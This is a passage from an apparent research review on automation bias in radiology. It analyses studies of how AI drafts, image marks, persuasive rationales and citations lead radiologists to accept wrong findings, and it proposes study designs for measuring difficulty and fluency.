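The best evidence that experience helps readers reject wrong suggestions concerns false alarms. In the mammography experiment, when the suggested category was too high, beginners followed it significantly more than both other groups. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. They list the lack of cases where the software missed an aneurysm as a limitation, and many of their readers assumed that it would rarely miss one.

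An expert may find a false alarm easier to reject than an omission. The mark or sentence gives a location, and someone who has seen thousands of vessel loops can recognise another. If the AI misses an aneurysm, the reader has to search every vessel, and an expert who trusts the software may search less thoroughly than usual. The breast-imaging residents did not have to search, because their cases were written descriptions that included every relevant finding. The advanced residents chose the right management in 96% of malignant cases even when the AI estimated a low risk, but this measures their judgement rather than their ability to find a cancer in an image. Eye tracking, which researchers used in a 2026 mammography study, is one way to test whether readers search less.

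In Yu and colleagues' data, AI overestimates did more harm than underestimates. When the AI overestimated a probability by 20 to 40 points, the radiologists' estimates moved about 2.9 points further from the reference, and when it underestimated by the same amount, they moved about 2.7 points closer. A draft report that invents findings might therefore be more harmful than one that leaves them out, but the researchers warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this pattern, because the AI's probabilities are related to the true ones. The radiologists also saw a probability for every finding, so even a low one may have prompted them to look for it, whereas a draft that omits a nodule may not mention nodules.

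### Ways to define difficulty

Difficulty is easier to define for a single error than for a whole case. An X-ray may show a large effusion that nobody misses and a faint nodule that most people miss, so putting the effusion on the wrong side and leaving out the nodule are errors of very different difficulty.

The most useful measure of case difficulty is usually the unaided error rate, the share of readers without a draft who make the same mistake. It describes what readers actually miss, and researchers already need it to calculate excess error acceptance. However, a precise estimate requires many readings. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is 23 percentage points with four readers and still 10 points with 20.

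Expert ratings are much cheaper, and researchers can collect them before the study begins. But an expert who knows where the nodule is may find it hard to judge how easily others would overlook it. Experts should rate the image before they learn the answer, or at least say how confident they would have been. Counting the abnormalities in a case is cheaper still, but it reflects the amount of work more than how visible any one finding is. A normal-looking X-ray with one faint nodule may be harder to read than an intensive-care image with six obvious problems.

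Invented findings need a different measure of difficulty, because readers almost never report a non-existent pneumothorax without prompting. An unaided error rate of zero would make every invented pneumothorax look equally easy to reject, even though some X-rays show a skin fold that can mimic one and others show nothing similar. Researchers could ask a separate group of readers a neutral question about each image, such as "Is there a right pneumothorax?", and measure difficulty by the share who wrongly answer yes. The question may suggest the finding, but it does so equally for every image.

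### Why other readers should set the difficulty

Using a study's own unaided readings to sort errors into easy and hard ones can create a false effect of difficulty. Suppose that 100 findings are equally difficult, each with a true miss rate of 30%. Five readers examine each image without a draft, and the researchers call a finding hard if at least three of them miss it. About 16 findings will be labeled hard by chance alone. Suppose also that when a draft omits one of the 100 findings, readers accept the omission 45% of the time in both groups.

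| Findings | Missed in the original unaided readings | Left out of reports with wrong drafts | Apparent excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called hard | 64% | 45% | −19 points |
| Called easy | 23% | 45% | +22 points |
| All | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

The true excess is 15 points for every finding, but the drafts seem to protect readers from hard errors and mislead them about easy ones. This is regression to the mean. The "hard" findings are only those that the five readers happened to miss more often, and a new group of readers would miss 30% of them. Using other readers to set the difficulty removes the effect, because their chance misses are unrelated to the study's results.

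The same problem arises when researchers use the same unaided readings both to rank readers by skill and to calculate how much AI helped them. Yu and colleagues showed this in their own data. When they measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more from AI, with about 0.3 points of benefit for each extra point of unaided error. When they measured skill on some cases and benefit on others, the relationship was no longer significant. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

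Studies with few readers can split them into two groups and use one group's unaided readings to set case difficulty when analysing the other. With 12 readers, for example, six can set the difficulty for the other six, and then the groups can switch. This requires no additional readings but makes each estimate less precise.

### Cases that are hard for people and for AI

People and AI often make mistakes on the same cases, because a faint or unusual finding provides little evidence for either to use. In the simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, for example, doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestion. Real drafts are therefore likely to be wrong most often in the cases where readers most need help.

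This invented example separates a case's difficulty from the correctness of its draft. A tool drafts reports on 200 X-rays. Each X-ray requires one yes-or-no judgment, so a reader who gets it wrong makes the same mistake as a wrong draft.

| X-rays | Number | Reader errors without draft | Reader errors with draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for readers, correct draft | 150 | 10% | 4% | −6 points |
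| Easy for readers, wrong draft | 10 | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Hard for readers, correct draft | 20 | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Hard for readers, wrong draft | 20 | 50% | 75% | +25 points |

The tool is wrong on 6% of the easy X-rays and half of the hard ones. Readers sign off on 60% of the errors in wrong drafts, and they make errors in 7% of reports that start from correct drafts. Misleading text accounts for only part of this 53-point difference, because readers working alone would have erred on 37% of the X-rays with wrong drafts. The excess is therefore 23 points. Using the unaided error rate for all 200 X-rays, which is 18%, would overstate the excess as 42 points.

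Whether difficulty matters also depends on the measure. The excess is only slightly larger for hard X-rays, at 25 points compared with 20 for easy ones. But readers working alone would have got only 50 of every 100 hard X-rays right, compared with 90 of every 100 easy ones. Wrong drafts therefore reversed at least 50% of the right answers on hard X-rays (25 of 50) and at least 22% on easy ones (20 of 90). These are minimums because wrong drafts can also prevent some errors.

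Logistic regression can test for an effect of difficulty by adding an interaction:

log-odds of an error = μ + *a* × wrong draft + *b* × difficulty + *c* × wrong draft × difficulty + Rⱼ + Cₖ

Here "wrong draft" is 1 for readings with a wrong draft and 0 for readings without any draft, and Rⱼ and Cₖ are the reader and case effects. If *c* is zero, a wrong draft multiplies the odds of an error by the same amount at every level of difficulty, but the change in percentage points can still vary greatly. With an odds ratio of 3.9, unaided error rates of 2%, 10%, 50% and 90% become about 7%, 30%, 80% and 97%. These are increases of 5, 20, 30 and 7 percentage points, with the largest for errors of moderate difficulty.

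### Evidence from hard cancers

The most direct evidence comes from research on software much older than today's drafting tools. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The original study had found that the software had no significant effect on average.

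The researchers defined the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers as the share of readers who missed it without the software. All 50 readers caught the 18 easiest cancers, and at least half missed each of the 15 hardest. The researchers measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell cancers from normal images and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

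The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the six most skilled readers' sensitivity for the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). Their sensitivity had more room to drop, since without the software they caught 40% of the hardest cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers.

The software also did poorly on the same cancers, correctly marking only four of the 15 hardest, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper elsewhere counts 45 correctly marked cancers rather than 41 in total. Skilled readers may have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. But Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect in either group when they analysed marked and unmarked cancers separately, so this explanation remains unproven.

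The size of the effect is uncertain because only six readers were in the most skilled group and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the software seemed to help and harm. They also used the same unaided readings to rank the readers and as the baseline for judging the software. A reader who happened to catch several hard cancers in that session was therefore more likely to enter the top group and to do worse the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely to have mattered much because their measure of skill was not significantly correlated with sensitivity (p = 0.08), but this is weak evidence. Choosing the hardest cancers from the same readings would have made those cancers look easier the second time, so the fall in sensitivity is hard to dismiss as an artefact.

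An earlier experiment, described by Bernstein and colleagues, supports the general idea. One group of readers interpreted mammograms with such software and another without it. When the software missed a cancer, 46% of readers without it recognised the cancer, compared with 21% of those who used it. These were hard cancers, since more than half of the unaided readers missed them. If the two groups were equally skilled, the 25-percentage-point difference means that the software led at least 54% of the readers who would have recognised the cancer unaided to miss it.

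Outside medicine, the 2021 study *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found in three experiments that people gave algorithmic advice more weight on difficult questions than on easy ones. This can be sensible if the advice is better than their own guess. It becomes over-reliance when the algorithm is less accurate on the difficult questions and people don't allow for that.

None of these experiments used a draft report. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that how often residents followed wrong AI estimates did not differ significantly between benign, intermediate and malignant cases, but these are diagnostic categories, not levels of difficulty. Rainey and colleagues noticed large differences in accuracy between examinations and suggested that some were harder, but did not include difficulty in their analysis. Readers probably accept more hard errors than easy ones, if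 only because they miss more of them when they read without help. How much a draft adds to that is still largely unknown.

### False alarms and missed cancers on chest X-rays

The sham-AI study by Bernstein and colleagues shows how much the unaided error rate can affect a comparison between kinds of error. Five radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up CT, and the sham AI was wrong about four cancers and eight healthy patients. The table uses the condition in which the radiologists expected the AI result to stay on record and saw no box around the suspicious area. The last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

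| | Cancers that the AI called normal | Healthy patients that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Errors with AI | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Excess | 30.3 points | 34.6 points |
| Right answers overturned, at least | 31% | 71% |
| Odds ratio | 18 | 6 |

The radiologists already wanted a CT for half of these healthy patients before they saw any AI result. This accounts for most of the difference in raw error rates, which makes them seem far more willing to accept a false alarm than a missed cancer. Both kinds of error rose by nearly the same amount after they saw the AI result. But they abandoned a much larger share of their right answers for the healthy patients, perhaps because they had been unsure about them from the start. The odds ratio instead shows a larger effect for missed cancers, because errors on the four cancers had been so rare without the AI.

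A study could therefore truthfully report that false alarms were worse, that missed cancers were worse, or that the two were about equal. Publishing the error rates with and without AI lets readers see why each conclusion is possible. The comparison also relies on only four cancers and eight healthy patients, which cannot represent all missed cancers and false alarms. The two errors have different consequences, and because an unnecessary CT is a cautious mistake, a radiologist may need less persuasion to make it.

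### Keeping the AI result on record

Bernstein and colleagues also tested two changes in how they presented the AI result to radiologists. In one condition, they told the radiologists that the AI result would not be kept in the patient's file. In another, the result would be kept and a box marked the suspicious area.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI called them normal | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI called them abnormal |
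|---|---|---|
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the radiologists believed the AI result would be deleted, they ordered significantly fewer unneeded CTs than when they believed it would be kept (p = 0.03). They also missed fewer cancers, but this could have been chance (p = 0.13). The researchers suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI if the disagreement is recorded, which fits the legal worries of the readers in the aneurysm study. The order of the conditions varied between radiologists, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. But the five radiologists read only eight such X-rays each, so 5.5 percentage points is about two of the 40 readings.

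The researchers' explanation for the effect of the box is less convincing. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) in the condition with boxes, but none of these four cancers had a box, since one appeared only when the AI called an X-ray abnormal. They propose that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without a box. However, the condition with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time. Practice or memory could have produced the same improvement, even with an average of nearly four months between sessions.

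Both questions also apply to drafting tools. A tool could link each sentence to the part of the image it describes, much as the box marked a suspicious area. A hospital also has to decide whether to store the original draft with the signed report. Researchers need the stored draft to count accepted errors, but radiologists who know that someone can compare the two versions may edit less freely or check more carefully. A study could randomly tell half its readers that the hospital will keep the draft and half that it will not, then compare how often the two groups accept each kind of planted error.

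## What persuasive explanations and citations do

Some AI tools give reasons for their conclusions or cite sources. Reasons could help a radiologist see where a wrong conclusion came from, or they could make it more convincing. Three studies from 2026 tested doctors with AI output of this kind, and their results seem at first to conflict. The doctors gave one answer to each case or question, usually a diagnosis, and none of the studies used full draft reports.

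### A well-argued error in chest imaging

The Seoul National University Hospital study, in which ten readers were randomly assigned to one of two models, also measured the quality of the models' arguments. The 100 cases were teaching cases the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology had published between 2018 and 2020, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. They included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET. Readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, first alone and later with the model's suggestion and rationale (its stated reasons).

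AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases and GPT-4o in 27%. Both models received the same clinical details, but GPT-5 also received a radiologist's written description of the images, while GPT-4o received the images themselves. AuntMinnie attributes the difference in accuracy to the written descriptions, but the newer model could account for part of it.

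The two accounts give the same hospital, journal (*Radiology*) and publication date (11 August), but RT Medical names Taehee Lee as the study's leader and AuntMinnie names Jiyoung Song. Omnicuris lists a similar paper on thoracic imaging from May 2026 with a J. Song as first author, so one outlet may have confused the two papers.

The main results are odds ratios, adjusted for other factors:

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
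|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Better rationale | Reader rejects a right suggestion | 0.79 |
| More expert reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| More confident reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

Suppose readers accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of right ones, and that the odds ratios refer to one point on the researchers' five-point quality scale. Rationales rated one point higher would then raise acceptance of wrong suggestions to 42% and lower rejection of right ones to 25%. Out of 100 suggestions from GPT-5, readers would accept about four more right ones and three more wrong ones, so the better rationales would make little difference on balance. Out of 100 from GPT-4o, they would accept one more right suggestion and nine more wrong ones.

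Expertise would roughly offset the effect of one extra point of rationale quality (0.54 × 1.71 = 0.92), but not of two. This fits the earlier evidence that experience only partly protects readers from wrong suggestions.

One case shows how a good rationale can mislead. A 50-year-old woman with a lump in the front of her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, which is usually benign, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, an aggressive cancer. Its rationale described a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura into the space between the ribs and took up contrast strongly but unevenly. The rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the model's diagnosis.

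A solitary fibrous tumour can have all of those features too. A reader could check each one against the CT, find the description accurate, and still have no good reason to prefer the sarcoma. To catch this kind of error, the reader has to consider what else would look the same.

AuntMinnie does not give the readers' first answers in this case, so some of the four may already have chosen synovial sarcoma when they worked alone. It does give first answers for a 61-year-old man with diabetes who had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers were wrong at first. The model suggested the right diagnosis with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5, and all five readers then chose that diagnosis.

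The researchers randomised the model but not the quality of the rationale, which makes the 1.71 harder to interpret. A model can most easily argue well for a wrong diagnosis when the images resemble that disease. In those cases, readers would be drawn to the same diagnosis even without a rationale. Because every reader first answered alone, the researchers could check how often a well-argued error matched the reader's own first answer.

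The study also found that readers were much more likely to use a suggestion well when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82), though less so if they were experts. This is weak evidence that hospitals should display a model's confidence, because a confident model may be correct more often, and correct suggestions are easier to use well.

RT Medical recommends that radiologists write down their own hypothesis before they consult a model. This advice is plausible because confident readers accepted errors less often, but the study did not test it, since no reader saw the model's answer first. The cases were also harder and more unusual than those in a normal day's work, and ten readers is a small sample for claims about expertise.

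### Step-by-step explanations and ranked lists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the format of the explanation. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list.

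A control group of radiologists worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, already an old model when the experiment ran in late 2025, and the researchers left its errors in. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. A third saw one diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning behind it.

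| What radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over control (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

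Where the last column has two figures, the lower is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and the higher is for wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations.

Step-by-step explanations led to the most accurate diagnoses. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher than with the plain answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the ranked list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists recognise when the model is wrong.

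The results for wrong diagnoses support this only in the comparison with ranked lists. GPT-4's step-by-step answer was wrong in four cases, and the 23 radiologists who saw it followed the error 28 times out of a possible 92, or 30.4%. Its plain answer was wrong in five cases, and the published percentages work out to 34 errors followed out of a possible 120, or 28.3%. Radiologists who saw no reasoning resisted wrong diagnoses about as well as those who saw the step-by-step reasoning.

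Errors in the reasoning also seem to have deterred few radiologists. When the AI's diagnosis was correct, they gave the same diagnosis 94.0% of the time if its step-by-step explanation was faulty and 90.8% of the time if the explanation was sound. They may have judged the diagnosis on its own merits and paid little attention to the steps. Radiologists who review draft reports the same way could leave a false finding in the text because it accompanies a correct impression.

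Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists often accepted wrong diagnoses from ranked lists because a list of named options discourages people from thinking of others. They cite research from the 1970s in which people overlooked possibilities that were missing from a diagram. But the wrong diagnoses in each format also came from partly different cases. The first diagnosis in the list was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was second, so these errors may have been closer calls. Random assignment made the groups of radiologists comparable, but it could not make the errors they saw comparable.

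The radiologists also gave no answer before they saw GPT-4's output. Some of those who "followed" a wrong diagnosis would have reached it alone. Because the data are public, another team could use the control group's answers to estimate how often that happened, then calculate the excess over that rate for each format.

### Checks for difficulty and model accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues divided the cases into ten easier and ten harder ones, based on how well the control group had done. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations tended to be more accurate than both the control group and those given ranked lists, on easier and harder cases alike. Using the control group's answers to define difficulty can exaggerate how much AI helps with hard cases, through regression to the mean. Comparisons between the three AI formats avoid this problem because they don't include the control group's answers.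 However, the analysis measures only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether radiologists accept more errors in hard cases.

Differences in GPT-4's accuracy are a bigger concern. It got 16 of 20 diagnoses right when asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 15 when asked for a plain answer. That one extra correct case could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between those groups, even if the explanations had no effect on the radiologists.

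After the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, step-by-step explanations still did better than plain answers (odds ratio about 1.7, 95% interval 1.1 to 2.5) and ranked lists (odds ratio about 2.8).

They then kept only the cases in which all three formats were right, or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Accuracy was 89.6% with plain answers, 95.8% with ranked lists and 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, compared with 77.6% in the control group. The advantage of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant, and ranked lists did slightly better.

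Those percentages correspond to eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right in all of them, because radiologists with ranked lists followed wrong diagnoses at least 63% of the time, and one wrong diagnosis among the eight would have capped their accuracy at about 92%. The restricted comparison therefore suggests that the format matters little when the AI is right, but it can't show which format best helps radiologists resist the AI's errors.

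A further analysis adjusted for decision time and the length of both the AI's text and the radiologists' answers. The gain from step-by-step explanations over the control group fell from 12.2 points to 4.6 (95% interval 1.0 to 8.1). This adjustment may be too strict, since an explanation that makes a radiologist stop and think will lengthen the decision, and adjusting for time then removes part of its benefit. But the length of the AI's text could account for some of the gain, since step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words and plain ones averaged 63.

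Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. If the more hurried radiologists quit because the explanations were long, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied sources instead of arguments. They built CORA, a system that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

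The researchers tried to make the passages easy to judge. Software highlighted the relevant sentences without access to CORA's choice. The physicians did not see which textbook or guideline a passage came from, and nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Overall, the physicians changed 64.3% of their own errors to CORA's right answer (RAIR) and kept 64.6% of their own right answers when CORA was wrong (RSR). Both rates depended heavily on whether they had judged at least one citation to be supportive:

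| Situation | Supportive citation | No supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support.

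Of the 23 right answers that became wrong over the whole study, 17 were harmful reversals. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so its answer can't have misled them, although a cited passage might have. Counting all 23 would overstate over-reliance by about a third.

The groups are small, but the gap of 57 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance. Treating the 48 decisions as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 79 points. The individual rates are much less certain. Chanda and colleagues give an interval of 17.2% to 52.6% for the rate of resistance in decisions with a supportive citation.

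The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The physicians rated the citations after they had seen CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who had begun to doubt their own answer might both see support in an ambiguous passage and switch to CORA's answer, even if the passage did not influence the switch. The researchers told physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but people may not be able to do so.

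Existing data could help separate these explanations. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions. Researchers could classify each citation by two physicians' ratings, which the third physician's private doubts could not affect, then test whether those ratings predict how often the third gave up a right answer. The number of wrong answers would still be small.

The physicians had some reason to trust citations. For those 192 questions, the researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three physicians had found a supportive citation. CORA was right on 92.9% of supported answers and 65.8% of the others. But most answers had support, and the percentages imply that 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers did too. A physician who checked only the unsupported answers would therefore miss nearly half of the errors.

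Chanda and colleagues call this problem grounding miscalibration, meaning that a source can seem to support an answer without this being a reliable sign that the answer is right. A passage may discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. A draft chest CT report could have a similar fault if it linked "enlarged since the previous scan" to an image from the correct earlier scan but at the wrong level of the lung.

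The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't isolate the effect of citations. They may have made physicians less likely to resist wrong answers overall, or unconvincing citations may have warned physicians and made them more likely to resist. The questions also came only from the 45.5% of the original collection for which CORA had rated its search results sufficient. They were exam-style questions with a list of possible answers, which physicians rarely have when treating real patients.

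Earlier work suggests that the effect extends beyond citations. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations made people report more trust in AI answers even when the citations were random. They also cite a 2024 study in *Radiology* in which explanations that marked the image made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses. RSNA, which publishes the journal, reports that 220 physicians in the study, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays alongside AI advice.

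### Do the results conflict?

In the Seoul study, better rationales went with more accepted errors. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the most detailed reasoning went with the most accurate diagnoses. But the studies compared different things:

| | Seoul study | Spitzer and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Weaker and stronger rationales | Formats of explanation | Citations that physicians did or did not find supportive |
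| Assigned at random? | No, only the model was | Yes | No |
| First answer recorded? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Form of the answer | Choice of diagnoses | Typed diagnosis | Multiple choice |

Suppose readers accept 20% of wrong diagnoses with a weak step-by-step explanation, 40% with a strong one, and 70% from a ranked list. If weak and strong explanations are equally common, the average for step-by-step explanations is 30%. A study comparing formats would then find step-by-step explanations much safer than lists, while a study comparing the quality of those explanations would find that readers accept wrong diagnoses twice as often when the explanation is strong.

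The similar results for plain answers and step-by-step explanations don't contradict the Seoul study either. Radiologists followed 28.3% of the errors with plain answers and 30.4% with explanations. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower with explanations to 14 points higher, and allowing for the small number of cases would widen it. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise 28.3% to about 40%, and that increase of about 12 points is within the interval.

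At least for those 20 cases, the result on overall accuracy carries more weight than either association because it comes from random assignment. None of the studies randomly assigned persuasive explanations to wrong answers to test whether people accept more errors as a result. Sánchez grades a result as a "signal" if it comes from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. By that definition, the findings on rationale quality and citations are signals.

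They are also about diagnoses rather than draft reports. A draft report usually has no separate rationale, but its findings can play the same part. For example, an accurate description of a well-defined nodule that takes up contrast unevenly can make a wrong impression of "synovial sarcoma" more convincing. Someone who checks the report line by line may confirm every finding and then sign the report with the wrong impression.

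The three studies offer little guidance on omitted findings. If the model never detects a nodule, its draft can't include an argument for leaving the nodule out, but it can describe the rest of the lungs in such detail that the reader assumes the search was thorough. Such fluent detail might discourage the reader from looking further, but an experiment on single diagnoses would not detect this effect.

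Studies that gave radiologists both reasoning and a report have mostly collected their opinions. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists worked with either a list of AI labels or the model's full reasoning and a structured report. They rated their trust and confidence about half a point higher with the reasoning and report, even when the AI only confirmed what they already thought. In the CT study by Myronenko and colleagues, two radiologists gave an average of 4.75 out of 5 to the statement that the reasoning contained no speculative or unsupported claims. Greater confidence is useful if the report is right, but neither result shows what happens when it is wrong.

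### A factorial design for fluency

None of these studies isolates fluency. The rationales that scored well in Seoul may have been better written, more accurate or more relevant to the case. Step-by-step explanations differed from ranked lists in length, number of diagnoses and depth of reasoning. To measure the effect of fluency alone, researchers have to change the writing and keep everything else the same.

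A factorial design combines every level of several factors. This one has three factors with two levels each, which makes eight versions of each draft: the finding is right or wrong, the prose is plain or polished, and the draft gives a reason or does not. Readings without a draft provide the unaided error rate.

Take an invented chest X-ray on which part of the right lower lobe has collapsed. The wrong drafts call it pneumonia:

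| | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | "Right lower lobe: pneumonia." | "Right lower lobe: pneumonia. White area there. Diaphragm edge lost." |
| Polished prose | "There is pneumonia in the right lower lobe." | "There is pneumonia in the right lower lobe, where a white area obscures the edge of the diaphragm." |

The four correct drafts are identical to the wrong ones, except that they say "partial collapse" instead of "pneumonia". The reason given for the diagnosis is true of the image and fits both diagnoses, much like the description of the chest wall tumour. An attentive radiologist can still catch the error in the wrong drafts, because nearby structures have shifted toward the collapsed lung. If the reason in the wrong drafts were also false, they would contain two errors, and the researchers would not know which one the reader had noticed.

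Polishing a draft must not change its content, including the degree of certainty. "Pneumonia" and "probable pneumonia", for example, are different claims. The polished and unpolished versions should also be close in length, and each should keep to one style throughout, since a single elegant sentence among fragments would attract attention.

Before the study begins, a separate group of radiologists should read the drafts without the images and rate how fluent, certain and informative they seem. The polished versions should score clearly higher for fluency and about the same for certainty and informativeness. Readers in the main study should not rate the text before they sign, because asking for a rating, as Chanda and colleagues did, makes people examine the text more closely.

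With 18 readers and 72 cases, researchers could rotate the nine conditions so that each reader sees every case once, with eight cases in each condition. This would give 576 readings with a wrong draft, and the draft would be polished in half of them. If polishing raised the error acceptance rate from 30% to 42%, about the effect of one point of quality in the earlier calculation, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the increase, provided that polish affects most readers similarly.

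The design can also test whether polish matters more when the draft gives a reason. Detecting this interaction would take about four times as many readings as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Lowering the share of wrong drafts to 20% would take another 96 correct drafts per reader. Each reader would then have 168 readings, or about five hours of work at 110 seconds each. The extra drafts need the same mixture of styles and reasons as the rest, because if they were all polished, readers could learn that plain drafts were more likely to be wrong.

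Researchers should compare how each factor affects readers' acceptance of correct and incorrect findings. Suppose readers accept 85% of correct findings and 30% of incorrect ones when the prose is plain. If polished prose raises these figures to 90% and 42%, it makes readers more likely to accept a finding whether or not it is correct. If giving a reason changes them to 90% and 20%, it helps readers tell correct findings from incorrect ones.

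Readers should include both residents and specialists, with enough of each to test whether expertise weakens the effect of polish. They should see the draft as soon as they open the case, as they would at work. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which diagnostic suggestions made general practitioners more accurate when given before the doctors formed their first hypotheses, but had little effect when given afterwards. A study that showed the draft later could therefore underestimate both the draft's benefit and its harm.

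The reasons could then vary as well. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports the answer, contradicts it, or is merely on the same topic, or with no evidence. In the collapsed-lung example, a draft could add "with no shift of nearby structures", which would be false but easy to check against the image. If readers caught more errors with that line than with the vague one, the best reasons for a drafting tool to give would be those a radiologist can quickly disprove if they are false.

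## Eye movements, edits and results from clinical use

When a radiologist signs a draft that omits a nodule, it counts as one accepted error, whether the radiologist never looked at that part of the lung or looked at the nodule and took it for a blood vessel. A reminder to search the whole lung might help a radiologist who skipped the area, but it would do little for one who saw the nodule and dismissed it.

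To distinguish these causes, researchers can record how readers work as well as what they sign. An eye tracker records fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Reporting software can log how long each report takes and what the reader changes. Most of these records are ambiguous:

| What the record shows | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
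|---|---|---|
| The reader barely looks at part of the image | The draft led the reader straight to an abnormality elsewhere | The draft didn't mention that part, so the reader didn't search it |
| The reader finishes quickly | Editing takes less time than dictating | The reader skipped some checks |
| The reader changes nothing | The draft was right | The reader missed its errors |
| The reader changes a lot | The reader corrected many errors | The reader reworded the draft and left its errors in |

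A few records are clearer, such as logs of which scans a radiologist opened. A radiologist who signs "unchanged since the previous scan" without opening the previous scan cannot have checked that line against the images. The logs are weaker evidence that a check was done well, because a radiologist who opened the scan may have compared the wrong part.

### Missed cancers on mammograms

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a tool from the company Lunit that marks suspicious areas and scores each out of 100. The tool missed 14 of the cancers and raised false alarms on 14 normal mammograms.

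| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity for the 14 normal mammograms with false alarms | 21% | 39% |

These percentages mean that the median reader caught 10 of the 14 cancers alone and only five or six with AI. The AI session always came second, but the order is unlikely to explain the drop, because having seen the images before should, if anything, have made the cancers easier to find.

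The false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Readers recalled fewer of these healthy women with AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI and two did with it. The AI had marked three areas on this mammogram, but with low scores of 35, 35 and 10. Readers may have taken a low score to mean that an area was probably harmless.

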